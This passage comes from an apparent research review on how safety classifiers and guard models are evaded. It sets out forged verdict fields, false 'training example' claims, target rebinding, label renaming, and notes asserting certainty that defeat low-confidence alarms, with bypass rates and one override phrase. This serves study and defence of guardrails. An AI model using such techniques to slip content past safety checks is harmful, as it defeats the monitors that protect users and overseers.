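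A much larger difference came from a sentence that asks only for a general explanation of why someone might do what the request describes, for a slide in a safety course. It got 56% of previously flagged requests past GPT-6 Astra and 9% past Jev. Each had missed 21 of the 100 harmful requests without the sentence, so including those, about 65 got past GPT-6 Astra and 28 past Jev.

The sentence combines a benign purpose with a narrower request, and Li and colleagues tested the two parts separately. The figures are bypass rates.

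| Added to the harmful request | Jev | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching purpose only | 0% | 6% | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Request for an explanation only | 0% | 56% | 57% | 53% | 55% | 32% |
| Both | 9% | 56% | 54% | 26% | 26% | 15% |

On the general-purpose judges, the narrower request accounted for nearly all of the effect. Adding the teaching purpose even halved the rate on the GLM judges, perhaps because mentioning warning signs marks the topic as dangerous. But when the researchers tested the purpose alone, they replaced the request for an explanation with a demand for full detail, which could have cancelled any benefit from the stated purpose.

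Jev cleared nothing when it received either part alone. With the request for an explanation, its average severity score fell from 2.53 to 2.23, still above the threshold of 2. A slightly stronger sentence or a slightly higher threshold might have removed much of its advantage.

According to Li and colleagues, Jev scores the harmful request inside the message, while the other judges score the answer that the message asks for. A judge may be right to clear a question about motives if the assistant then explains only the motives, but the study doesn't test what an assistant would write. The gap between 9% and 56% is therefore better evidence that Jev is strict than that it resists manipulation. Strictness would also help explain why Jev flagged 27% of benign requests, the most of any judge.

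The combined sentence weakened Jev's decision on 19 of 79 flagged requests, and seven of those passed outright. Jev's confidence on the severity question was below 0.7 for all seven, so a developer who sends low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer would have caught them.

Jev also showed no clear advantage over the other judges on requests translated into Chinese. Once the researchers had translated all the requests, every judge's bypass rate was between 8% and 14%, with overlapping intervals. A first test had shown 8% for Jev and 23–38% for the others, but it was faulty because the model doing the translating had silently refused 43% of the requests.

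### Forged verdicts

Jev accepts structured data as well as plain text, so an attacker may be able to add fields that look like the output of an earlier safety check. Li and colleagues tried eight such forgeries on the moderation task, and none got a request past Jev. The same forgeries, written into a prompt, got up to 9% of requests past the general-purpose judges.

Forgeries did work on phishing. Of the 62 emails Jev had flagged, 19% got past it with forged moderation fields, 24% with a forged verdict from another moderation service, and 29% with both. That 29% is only 18 emails, with a 95% interval from 18% to 40%. The combined forgery also got 33% past GPT-6 Astra and 28% past GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8–11% past the GLM judges. Jev's typed output therefore gave it no clear advantage or disadvantage on phishing compared with the GPT models.

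These results look like persuasion. The forgery evidently had to include a verdict on the content, and an unusual structure alone was not enough. Fields that only claimed an administrator's approval or imitated a system message got just 3–5% of emails past Jev.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the kind of judgment involved, since moderation has explicit rules to check, whereas a phishing verdict depends on the sender, links, urgency and tone together. That may be right, but the tests also differ in how far an attack has to move the scores. A harmful request passes moderation only if every relevant probability falls below 0.35, and few of the requests that Jev flagged were near the blocking threshold. In the phishing test, only one probability has to fall below 0.5.

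The moderation questions also include one about jailbreaks, and two of the forgeries made Jev more likely to answer "yes" to it. The phishing test had no such question, and adding one would show whether Jev's resistance comes from the type of task or from having a question that detects tampering.

In a routing test, Jev and the general-purpose judges had to choose between an agent's proper next step and an action planted by the attacker. None chose the attacker's action more than 1% of the time. But the average probability that Jev gave to that action rose by 0.064, compared with at most 0.015 for the other judges. Counting only final choices would miss this difference, although it's unclear whether the shift makes Jev easier to attack.

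The researchers also let an attacker try up to eight combinations of phrases on each of 50 flagged requests. The attacker succeeded on five requests against Jev and 11 against GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance. Hiding the probabilities gave little protection, since an attacker who saw only the final action succeeded on four requests against Jev and 14 against GPT-6 Astra. Most of the phrases came from attacks designed for chat models, which favours Jev. But Jev's speed helps the attacker, and the whole search against it took about 200 seconds and cost five cents.

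### Whether phishing is a fair test of Llama Guard

The study's highest bypass rate was against Llama Guard 3, which flagged 52 of 100 phishing emails. A sentence describing the email as a training example got 62% of those 52 past it, leaving about 20 caught. The same sentence got none past Jev and between 0% and 28% past the general-purpose judges. Llama Guard 3 gave the same verdict every time an email was repeated, so random variation doesn't explain the result.

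Detecting phishing is an awkward task for Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to recognise content that violates a harm policy. Its non-violent crimes category might cover fraud, but a phishing email usually reads like an ordinary message from a bank or a colleague, and the harm lies in a false sender or a dangerous link. Li and colleagues don't state what policy they gave Llama Guard 3. The model flagged 10% of legitimate emails, while the other judges flagged at most 1%.

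The claim that a phishing email is a training example is also relevant to a harm policy, because a real training example is acceptable in a security course. A content moderator could reasonably clear such an example, but a phishing filter can't rely on the claim, because the email's sender may have written it.

The result is therefore a good reason for caution about using Llama Guard 3 as a phishing filter, but weak evidence about how easily a false claim would get a bomb recipe past it. Some of the effect may not depend on the claim, since Kanwat found that harmless unlabelled text got 41.2% of flagged requests past the smaller Llama Guard 3. Li and colleagues did test harmless newsletter text around the emails, but neither it nor any other attack in the study reached the 62%.

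The same training-example sentence raised the share of attacks that Prompt Guard 2 flagged from 66% to 100%, but these attacks were instructions hidden in tool results. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained to detect injections treats a remark about the input as a sign of an attack. The contrast with Llama Guard 3 can't show that a classification head resists persuasion better than a generated label, because the two classifiers had different tasks. Prompt Guard 2 might also flag a harmless document that contained the same sentence.

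Prompt Guard 2 performed poorly even when it wasn't under attack. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it would have flagged none of the hidden instructions, whose median score was 0.002. The 86M model reached the 64% in the table only after the researchers lowered the threshold until it flagged 5% of clean tool results. The 22M model still caught only 11% of the hidden instructions. An instruction planted in a tool result needn't contain the explicit override attempt that Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect.

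### Changing the readout on the same model

Matched models give a better idea of what the readout contributes. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) used an encoder and a decoder from the Ettin family, each with about 400 million parameters and both with the same tokenizer, pretraining recipe and pretraining text. They trained the decoder on 29,095 prompts in three ways: with a classification head, with a generated "safe" or "unsafe", and with a generated verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. They trained the encoder with a classification head. All the models started from base checkpoints.

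The first two columns below give balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of harmful prompts and the share of benign prompts that a model labels correctly. Guessing would give 50%. WildJailbreak contains plain and disguised prompts, both harmful and benign. The last column shows how many prompts each model flagged that look harmful but are harmless. The trained models' figures are averages over 9 or 15 training runs in which the researchers updated all the weights.

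| Model | Prompts like the training data | WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder with a head | 80.8% | 56.5% | 53.3% |
| Decoder with a generated verdict | 81.3% | 57.7% | 45.7% |
| Decoder with a verdict, then a reason | 82.6% | 68.7% | 34.2% |
| Encoder with a head | 84.6% | 69.6% | 27.1% |
| Ministral 3 8B Instruct, prompted only | 76.8% | 77.7% | 2.6% |

On familiar prompts, the generated verdict scored 0.6 points above the head, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 1.4. Training with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model, gave a similar difference of 0.7 points. Any general advantage of either readout is therefore small, at least for this decoder and these prompts.

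The architecture made more difference. With a classification head on each, the encoder scored 3.9 points above the decoder on familiar prompts and 13 points above it on WildJailbreak. Training the decoder to write a reason after its verdict raised its WildJailbreak score by 11 points, even though the reason comes too late to affect that verdict. Two guards with the same output step can therefore perform very differently on jailbreak prompts because of their training.

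The WildJailbreak scores are less useful for comparing the readouts because the head received up to 256 tokens of each prompt and the generative versions only 128. More than 80% of the disguised harmful prompts were longer than 128 tokens, so the generative versions received most of these without their endings. The difference in the last column is also hard to interpret, because repeated training runs of the same design varied by as much as 13–18 points.

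Alderete and colleagues measured the classifiers' accuracy but did not attack them. WildJailbreak's disguised prompts imitate attacks on chat assistants and were not adapted to change these classifiers' scores. In one check that comes close to an evasion test, writing the prompts in capital letters lowered the models' balanced accuracy by 8 to 23 points, even though the requests stayed the same. That drop could come from missed harmful prompts, false alarms or both, so it can't be converted into a bypass rate.

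### Encoders that judge the replies to attacks

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained two Ettin encoders to judge whether a chat model's reply was harmful. They tested the encoders on 42,899 exchanges with four chat models, using four ways of making a request. The simplest is to send the request straight to the chat model. Context manipulation places the request in an academic, fictional or professional setting, and escalation leads up to it over several turns. Decomposition splits it into four innocent-looking questions, then has the chat model combine its answers.

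The table gives the share of harmful items that each judge missed. The last column gives the share of all exchanges, harmful or not, that each judge flagged.

| Judge | Single turn | Context manipulation | Escalation | Decomposition | All exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin encoder, 150M | 30.5% | 39.3% | 33.2% | 50.6% | 4.8% |
| Ettin encoder, 400M | 13.2% | 18.3% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 13.4% |
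| Llama Guard 3 | 58.3% | 53.1% | 61.8% | 54.5% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.8% | 63.2% | 74.8% | 67.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 2.6% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 25.1% |

Both encoders missed fewer harmful items than either version of Llama Guard under every technique. The smaller encoder flagged only slightly more exchanges than Llama Guard 4, so a lower threshold probably does not fully explain the difference. Claude missed almost no harmful items, but about four fifths of what it flagged was not labeled harmful.

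Jeon and colleagues trained the encoders on replies obtained with the same four techniques, though from different questions, and labeled the replies by majority vote of seven judges. Meta did not train Llama Guard for this test. The encoders' lead may therefore come mostly from more relevant training data rather than from their architecture or heads.

The test labels are also a problem. The paper describes them as labels for the original prompts, so a polite refusal of a harmful request would be labeled harmful, and a judge that cleared it would be marked as missing it. The published rates also imply that only about 5% of the exchanges are labeled harmful, which is hard to reconcile with that description because JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests alone make up about 7% of the 1,400 source prompts. The miss rates are best taken as a rough ranking.

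As in the study by Alderete and colleagues, the attacks target a chat model rather than the judge. Decomposition and escalation are meant to get a harmful answer out of the chat model, and the judge then sees only the final question and reply. This is a useful test of accuracy in difficult cases because the judge can miss harm that was spread over earlier turns. The test can't show what would happen if an attacker wrote the text to change the judge's verdict.

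### What a head removes and what it leaves

Knowing that a classifier has a "head" reveals little about how exposed it is to attack. In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) cut off a model's upper layers and trained a simple linear classifier on the hidden state of a middle layer. With Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct, this classifier had 897 trainable parameters and reached an F1 score of 0.95 on harmful content. The underlying model is an instruction-tuned decoder, but its input contains no written policy or question for an attacker to imitate.

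*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a 0.3-billion-parameter guard that is built on an encoder and generates no text. Its input still contains instructions of a sort, since the task and label names come first, followed by a separator and the text to be judged. A small output network scores the hidden state at each label's position.

That hidden state depends on the whole input, including the attacker's text. An ordinary head has a fixed vector for each label, but in GLiGuard the text can change how the model represents the labels. GLiGuard introduces its tasks and labels with reserved markers, which may be harder to forge than plain words. It also flags a text if either the safety verdict or the harm categories indicate a problem, so an attacker has to change both. Both use the same encoding of the text, though, so a single change to the text might alter both.

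Neither paper tests such attacks. Sawtell and colleagues deliberately used harmful texts that nobody had altered to evade filters. They also took their harmful examples from one collection and their harmless ones from another, so a classifier could partly separate them by style. Zaratiana and colleagues report an average F1 of 87.7% on harmful prompts, close to the 89.4% of the best larger guard they tested. They plan to make GLiGuard less sensitive to harmless trigger words and better at recognising harmful intent in role-play, both of which matter for evasion.

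The first Prompt Guard shows that an encoder with a classification head is not robust by design. Robust Intelligence's *Bypassing Meta’s LLaMA Classifier* (2024) showed that trivially reformatting 450 attack prompts the model had caught got 449 of them past it. The attack worked by evasion alone, without an instruction for the classifier to obey or a second task for it to grade.

The first Prompt Guard was also weak against ordinary injections when an application could tolerate very few false alarms. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) set each detector's threshold so that it flagged only 0.1% of harmless inputs. At that setting, Prompt Guard caught 9.4% of the injections, while the paper's own detector caught 65.3%. The paper's detector had an advantage because it was trained on another part of the same benchmark, but Prompt Guard's low detection rate is a problem for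 developers regardless of the comparison.

### No comparison isolates the checkpoint

The table sets out what changes in each comparison and whether the researchers attacked the classifier itself.

| Comparison | Readout | Architecture | Checkpoint | Classifier attacked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, eight systems | Varies | Varies, not stated for Jev | Varies, not stated for Jev | Yes |
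| Kanwat, five guards | Label words | Decoders | Varies along with size, data and prompt | Yes |
| Alderete and colleagues, trained Ettin models | Varied separately | Varied separately | Base | No |
| Jeon and colleagues, encoders and judges | Varies along with architecture | Varies | Varies | No |
| Zaratiana and colleagues, GLiGuard and larger guards | Varies along with architecture | Varies | Varies | No |
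| Sawtell and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 with and without a new head | Varies along with training data and layer | Same | Same | No |

The studies that attack classifiers compare finished products, and the study with matched models doesn't attack them. None changes only the checkpoint.

A guard might be safer if it is built from a base checkpoint. Jatmo, a 2023 defence against prompt injection, fine-tunes a base model for a single task, so the finished model has never had general training in following instructions. A guard also has a single task, so the same approach could suit it. But guard training can also teach a model to follow instructions, so starting from a base checkpoint may not prevent this.

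The results from Li and colleagues give little support to the inheritance argument, which holds that chat training makes a classifier accept claims in the text. Llama Guard 3 8B started from a pretrained model, yet a false claim got more flagged emails past it than past any of the general-purpose judges, which have extensive training in following instructions. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because phishing was an unfamiliar task for Llama Guard 3.

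Llama Guard 3 8B was built from the pretrained version of a model, and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard from the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Of the two, Young reported conversational replies only from the Nemotron guard. Inherited chat behaviour could explain this difference, but the two developers also used different training data and prompts, so the checkpoint isn't the only possible cause.

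### The experiment that would settle it

A proper test would give the base and instruction-tuned versions of one decoder the same guard training, once with a classification head and once with a generated verdict. Comparing the four guards would show the separate effects of instruction tuning and the output method, and whether the effect of one depends on the other. This test is hard to run on encoders because the usual ones have no instruction-tuned version.

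A chat template is familiar to the instruction-tuned version but new to the base version, so a difference between the two could come from the template alone. Running the experiment with both a chat template and a plain layout would show whether it does.

Before any attack, the researchers should set each guard's threshold so that all four guards flag the same share of benign texts. They should then attack only harmful texts that all four flag, and publish the scores as well as the verdicts. Otherwise a guard could look robust only because its scores started further from the threshold.

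The attacks should include neutral filler, several wordings of commands and false claims, and forged tasks with both harmless and harmful decoys. If chat training leaves a tendency to obey instructions, commands should work better on the guards built from the instruction-tuned checkpoint, while filler should work about equally well on all four guards. If guard training creates the weakness, guards from both checkpoints should be about equally vulnerable to forged tasks. Repeating the experiment with more guard training would also help distinguish these explanations, because an inherited tendency should fade, whereas a weakness created by guard training should persist or grow.

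The test would have to be larger than most of those described so far, because commands alone often have bypass rates of only a few per cent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 10% at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 430 flagged requests per guard if the guards were tested on separate samples. With 100 requests per guard, the second rate would have to be about 17% to be detected as reliably. Using the same requests for every guard would reduce the number needed, but each guard would still need several training runs because the Ettin models varied so much from one run to the next.

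## Whether a fixed set of labels narrows the attack surface

The term "attack surface" can cover the text an attacker is able to send, the harm a successful attack can do, and the chance that someone notices the attack. Limiting a guard to the labels "safe" and "unsafe" doesn't restrict the text. It prevents several kinds of harm that are possible with a chat model that can write anything, but it doesn't prevent the harm a guard is meant to stop, which is unsafe content being accepted as safe. It can also make some failures harder to notice.

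### What fixed labels rule out

A model that returns only probabilities over a list of answers can't write a disinformation article, recite its system prompt or call a tool that isn't on the list. In OpenAI's hijacking test, users often got gpt-oss-safeguard to output a forbidden phrase. A version limited to label probabilities couldn't have output the phrase.

Restricting a model to a fixed set of outputs gives an attacker fewer goals to pursue. This can help an agent a lot, because the developer can leave dangerous actions off the list. It helps a safety classifier much less. The classifier must be able to answer "safe" or it would block everything, and a false "safe" is all the attacker needs. Fixed labels also keep an attacker from making the classifier write something harmful, but that is worth less to the attacker because users rarely see the classifier's output.

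Fixed labels restrict the classifier's output, but its verdict still depends on the attacker's text. Rejecting any output that isn't a permitted label can't stop target rebinding, for example, because that attack produces a permitted label.

### How a restricted readout can hide a failure

A developer can impose fixed labels on an existing generative guard by reading the logits of the two label words and ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose a harmful request distracts such a guard from its task. It gives a probability of 0.90 to words that would begin a chatty reply, 0.06 to "safe" and 0.04 to "unsafe". The software keeps only the last two numbers and rescales them to add up to 1:

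P(unsafe) = 0.04 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.40.

The score of 0.40 is below 0.5, so the software allows the request. The developer can't tell from the score that the guard failed to classify the text, because a guard that had classified it and found it borderline, with 0.60 on "safe" and 0.40 on "unsafe", would have returned the same score. If the developer had let the guard write its answer, it would have written a chatty reply with no label, and the software could have blocked the request for that reason.

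The missing warning is easy to restore if the developer can see the original probabilities. In this example, the probabilities of the two labels add up to 0.10, whereas a working guard should put nearly all of its probability on them. The developer can measure this total on ordinary traffic and block any text with an unusually low total. The total should include variants such as "Safe" with a capital letter, or a harmless change of format will look like a failure. The developer can also use 1 − P(safe) as the score, with P(safe) taken from the whole vocabulary. That gives 0.94 in the example, because the probability of every output other than "safe" is added to the score. When the two labels hold nearly all the probability, this score is almost the same as the usual one.

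For a guard that writes its verdict, the equivalent rule is to treat any output without a valid label as "unsafe". This causes some false alarms. It also lets someone who can edit a shared document get it blocked by adding text that confuses the guard, but that is usually better than letting harmful content through.

These checks detect an attack only if it stops the guard from answering with one of the labels. If an attack makes the guard assign a probability of 0.98 to "safe", the total probability on the labels is still close to 1 and the output still parses, so the checks miss it.

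Typed decision models divide all their probability among the developer's options even when none of them fits, so a developer can't detect a poor fit by checking the total probability on those options. RLCD, one of five open-weight typed models that Azizi and colleagues tested, does have an output for insufficient evidence, which a developer could treat as a decision to block.

### A Llama Guard with twenty output tokens

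*Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Llama Guard 3 1B that is small enough to run on a phone and can output only a fixed set of tokens. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, but a Llama Guard verdict uses only 20 of them: "safe", "unsafe", the category numbers and a few separators. Meta deleted the output vectors for the others. This cut the output layer from 262.6 million parameters to 40,960 and saved 131 MB, leaving a model of 440 MB.

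The pruned guard can't write a conversational reply because it can no longer output the words it would need. This removes the risk Inan and colleagues warned about, that someone could misuse the guard as a chat model.

But the vectors for "safe" and "unsafe" remain, so the gap between their logits stays the same for a given hidden state. An attack that flips the verdict by changing the hidden state would therefore work with or without the deleted tokens.

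Pruning also makes it harder to detect when a guard model has been diverted from its task. In the earlier example, the 0.90 probability of a chatty reply would be redistributed among the remaining tokens. Unless a stray digit or comma received much of it, "safe" and "unsafe" would together receive nearly all the probability, as they do when the guard is working properly. Fedorov and colleagues expand the 20 outputs back to the full vocabulary so that existing software keeps working. A developer who didn't know about the pruning might run the check on the label total without realising that it can hardly ever fail.

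Meta pruned the output layer to save memory, not to improve security. Its researchers measured accuracy, which in English was slightly better than that of the uncompressed 1B model (an F1 of 0.904 against 0.899), but did not report testing any attacks. They warn that the guard may be open to prompt injection. Kanwat's forgeries got every flagged item past the uncompressed Llama Guard 3 1B. The compressed model also has fewer layers and was trained differently, so it might do better or worse against them, but removing unused words from its output gives no reason to expect it to resist these forgeries.

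### When the only choice is between tools

The case for fixed answers is stronger for agents. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested Jev, a typed decision model, on choosing an agent's next step. The test used 510 cases from InjecAgent, a public benchmark, pairing each of 30 attacker goals with each of 17 user tasks. Jev's input was the user's request, the actions taken so far and the latest tool result, which contained the attacker's instruction. Its options were to finish the task, call the user's tool again or call the tool the attacker wanted.

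Jev chose the attacker's tool in 9 of the 510 cases, or 1.8%. On average, the instruction raised the probability of that tool by 0.043. A version that opened with a standard command to ignore all previous instructions never succeeded and raised the probability by only 0.009. The command is supposed to make a chat model obey, but it weakened the attack on Jev, although the experiment can't show why.

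Wu and Lim then let the attacker see the probabilities and try 24 variations on each case, keeping a change only if it raised the target's probability. The highest probability found in each case averaged 0.084, up from 0.043, but only 18 attacks (3.5%) succeeded, up from 9. An attack counted as successful if its final text made Jev choose the attacker's tool in at least three of five new calls. The 95% interval is wide, from 0% to 10%, because 14 of the 18 successes involve the same attacker goal, an emergency dispatch.

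These rates are low, but fixed options may not be the reason. Wu and Lim did not run the same decisions through a model that generates text, and they decline to rank the two kinds of model. Jev returned only actions on the list, but the attacker's text still changed their probabilities. Wu and Lim conclude that restricting a model to valid outputs is separate from making it resist injection.

A guard is also in a weaker position than Jev was here. Jev could tell the right action from the user's request, which the attacker couldn't change. A guard that screens a user's message has little to go on except text that the attacker wrote. Wu and Lim's results are weak evidence that this matters. After the search, 5 of 30 attacks succeeded when the tool result consisted mainly of the attacker's text, compared with 13 of 480 when the text sat inside a larger result. But all five successes came from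 one user task, and Wu and Lim present this comparison as exploratory.

### Five classifiers that sort the news

Higher rates come from a task unrelated to safety. For *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had five systems sort 200 news articles into world news, sports, business, and science or technology. For each article, they picked one of the three wrong topics at random as the attacker's target, then added text that named it. They tested five kinds of text in three positions. They count a hijack when the system's answer changes to the target, and they exclude articles that the system had already put in the target category.

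OpenAI's commercial gpt-6-luna and the open-weight open-bosun are typed decision models. Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash are general language models that answer with an option letter, and the researchers read the probabilities of the letters. The fifth system is an encoder trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one text supports another. It receives the article and a statement such as "the topic is sports", and scores how well the article supports the statement.

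| System | Correct without an attack | Attacked calls hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| open-bosun | 78% | 54% |
| NLI encoder | 90% | 30% |
| gpt-6-luna | 84% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 89% | 18% |
| Kimi-K3 | 88% | 15% |

Every answer came from the permitted list of four topics, but 15% to 54% of the attacks still changed the answer to the topic the attacker wanted. The NLI encoder is the most telling case because it neither generates text nor works as a chat model. It can fail without following instructions, because a note saying that editors filed an article under world news does support the statement that the article's topic is world news.

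Claims also worked better than commands on the other systems. In a separate run, the researchers compared two texts that both demanded full confidence in the target, one beginning with the note about the editors and the other with a command to ignore all earlier instructions. On gpt-6-luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, the text with the note hijacked 95–99% of calls, while the text with the command hijacked 2–14%. In another run on these three systems, the note alone hijacked 21–60% of articles. Adding a short sentence stating that the label was certain, without any command, raised this to 79–90%.

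Yao and colleagues tested no dedicated safety classifiers, so none of these figures is a bypass rate for a guard. They also never prompted the systems to disregard instructions inside an article. False claims are unusually effective in this task because a newspaper's own filing category is good evidence of an article's topic, and a classifier has reason to rely on it. A note that a request for a bomb recipe has been approved is much weaker evidence that the request is harmless.

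### Why an alarm for low confidence misses most hijacks

Classifiers with fixed labels usually return probabilities, which a developer might hope to use to detect attacks. The simplest method is to flag any input for which the chosen label has an unusually low probability. This requires no knowledge of the attacker's goal and almost no extra computation. Yao and colleagues tested how well it would work.

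Hijacked answers appeared to be distinguishable from clean ones on four of the five systems, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.90. On the fifth, open-bosun, the AUROC was 0.55, which is close to guessing.

An alarm that flags low-confidence answers can have a high AUROC and still miss every hijacked answer. Suppose a classifier gives 100 clean answers, 94 with a confidence of 0.99 and six with confidences between 0.50 and 0.70, while every hijacked answer has a confidence of 0.80. The AUROC is 0.94, because each hijacked answer has lower confidence than 94% of the clean ones. But if the developer tolerates false alarms on only 5% of clean answers, the cut-off must be below 0.70 to avoid flagging all six low-confidence clean answers, and the alarm then catches none of the hijacked ones.

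The real systems behaved much like this. Yao and colleagues set each alarm on 100 clean articles so that at most 5% of them would trigger it. On gpt-6-luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, the cut-off was a confidence between 0.62 and 0.70. They then tested the alarms on 200 new articles with two texts: the note about the editors, and the same note followed by a sentence that called the label certain and asked for full probability.

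| System | Hijacked by the note | Of these, missed by the alarm | Hijacked by the note with a claim of certainty | Of these, missed by the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 60% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
| Kimi-K3 | 27% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 21% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| NLI encoder | 49% | 87% | 63% | 91% |
| open-bosun | 86% | 97% | 91% | about 98% |

(The last figure for open-bosun is calculated from rounded percentages.)

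The exact rates for the plain note are uncertain because each cut-off depends on a handful of unsure clean answers. For the first three systems in the table, the 95% intervals run from as low as 21% to as high as 100%. Across four runs with different articles, positions or ways of setting the cut-off, the alarm missed 42–76% of the plain note's hijacks on these systems. When the note included the claim of certainty, the alarm missed at least 92% in both runs that tested it. Hijacked answers in those runs were still somewhat less confident than clean ones (AUROC 0.70–0.79), but nearly all of them were well above the cut-off.

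The extra sentence works because the attacker's text can influence the confidence as well as the label. When the researchers named a probability in the note, the probabilities in the systems' answers tended to follow it. On 83 articles that gpt-6-luna misfiled at every requested value, the median probability of the target label rose from 0.72 when the requested value was 0.5 to 0.98 when it was 1.0. On open-bosun, text chosen using the system's probabilities made hijacked answers more confident than clean ones, so the alarm would have flagged the clean answers first.

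Two of the systems, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, also needed the kind of rescaling that can hide a failure, because they return only their five most likely tokens. At least one of the four options was missing on 83% of calls to Kimi-K3 and 12% of calls to Qwen3.8-Flash. Yao and colleagues gave the missing options almost no probability and rescaled the rest. They then repeated the analysis with the missing options given the highest probability they could have had. The results for the claim of certainty barely changed, but for a milder text on Kimi-K3, the share of calls that were hijacked and also got past the alarm fell from 61% to 40%. A reported confidence of 0.95 may therefore be misleading when a developer can see only a few tokens.

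Wu and Lim's results are more encouraging for this kind of alarm. Jev returns a separate confidence value, and in the final round of attacks, only 5 of 2,550 calls chose the attacker's tool with a confidence of 0.7 or more, all in the same case. Holding back every decision below 0.7 would have stopped nearly all the hijacks. This threshold would be less useful if many ordinary decisions also fell below it. The attacks also did not specifically target the confidence value.

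### Confidence when the labels are "allow" and "block"

Low confidence was an even less reliable warning of errors in safety decisions. Azizi and colleagues tested typed decision models as guardrails on three public datasets of prompt injections, jailbreaks and toxic messages, and attacked them by adding harmless text or false claims. For the 1,410 decisions that an attack reversed, they measured how far the probability of "block" was from 0.5. The average distance was 0.149 before the attack and 0.151 after it, so the models were about as confident in the wrong answers as they had been in the right ones.

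Sending low-confidence cases to a human helped very little. With no review, the guardrails allowed 60.1% of the attacked items that they should have blocked. Reviewing the least confident 5% of decisions lowered this to 56.7%, and even when humans reviewed 46% of the attacked items, it fell only to 25.3%.

The two studies differ because their classifiers had different levels of confidence before the attack. Most of the news classifiers had very high confidence on clean articles, so a hijack nearly always lowered it. The guardrails started with little confidence. When LAYA-TD, one version of the typed model Laya, correctly blocked a text in these datasets, its median probability for "block" was only 0.57. An attack could move that to 0.43 and leave the decision exactly as far from 0.5 as before. A decision's distance from 0.5 before the attack did predict whether it would flip, but that distance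 can't be measured in use because the guard receives the text with the attack already in it.

Such thin margins also mean that an attacker needs to add very little text. In a set of invented agent actions, LAYA-TD applied one of the six policies well, blocking every violation when there was no attack. After the researchers added six lines of routine server messages, it allowed 63% of those violations. Under the same attack, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model whose decisions were read from the probabilities it gave the option names, allowed none. Across all six policies, the server messages never made the chat model allow more than 10.4% of the actions it had correctly blocked. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a purpose-built typed interface provides the protection, although the chat model was also much larger and missed most of the harmful items in the public datasets.

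### When the list of labels is itself an input

A typed decision model takes its list of options as input, so the list can expose it to attacks that a plain classification head doesn't face. Azizi and colleagues tested this with a less common kind of attacker, one who can rename the options. They changed only the name of the permissive option and kept its written definition and the text to be judged the same.

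With the right choice of name, the four models that read the names allowed between 93% and 100% of prohibited actions. Some already allowed most of them, but Qwen2.5-7B had allowed only 5% on average, the lowest share of the four. A single new name raised that to 100% on all six policies, and trying ten names at random raised it to 89% on average. The researchers tried 198 names, and even some unrelated nouns worked.

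The attack had no effect on two models whose software passes only the definitions to the network and uses the names to look up the answer. A developer can avoid this weakness by never letting an outside source name the options. Still, adding a typed interface to a chat model can enlarge the set of inputs that a developer has to protect. Keeping the names from the network also did not protect the two models against attacks in general. With the six server messages present, one of them, von, allowed 41.1% of the actions that it had correctly blocked without them.

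### Would more labels help?

Adding more labels gives the attacker's preferred answer more competitors, but it made practically no difference in Wu and Lim's test of Jev. They gave Jev eight options instead of three, drawing the extra ones from the same library of tools. The attacker's tool won in 8 of the 510 cases, compared with 9 before, and its average probability rose by 0.038 instead of 0.043. The extra tools were irrelevant to the user's task, so they rarely competed seriously with either the correct action or the attacker's.

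Giving a guard more labels can help the attacker if the software takes the most likely one. Suppose a guard replaces "unsafe" with seven harm categories, and gives a harmful text a probability of 0.30 for "safe" and 0.10 for each category. The most likely label is "safe", even though the harm categories add up to 0.70. A developer can avoid this by adding up the harm categories before comparing them with "safe", much as Kanwat did with Qwen3Guard's labels. Llama Guard's format also avoids it, because the guard first labels the text "safe" or "unsafe" and names the categories afterwards.

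Adding the scores of the unsafe categories together makes the verdict a two-way decision again, so the attacker still has to raise the score for "safe" above that total. The extra labels may still help a human reviewer see why the guard flagged something.

### Would several yes-or-no questions help?

In another design, the classifier answers separate questions, such as whether the text promotes violence, whether it seeks help with a crime and whether it tries to manipulate a model. The software blocks the text if any answer is "yes", so an attacker has to get a "no" to every question.

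How much harder extra questions make an attack depends on whether their answers fail together. For example, four questions might each flag a certain kind of harmful text, and an attack might turn each answer to "no" half the time. If the failures were independent, all four would happen together only about 6% of the time (0.5 to the fourth power). If one change to the text turned all four answers at once, the attack would still succeed 50% of the time, and the extra questions would add no protection.

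The answers will probably fail together, because the questions usually go to the same model, which reads the same text each time. For example, if target rebinding makes the guard judge a harmless decoy instead of the real request, "no" is the correct answer to every question about harm. An attacker might not need to know the questions, since a generic safety question worked nearly as well as the real one in Kanwat's attack on Shieldstral.

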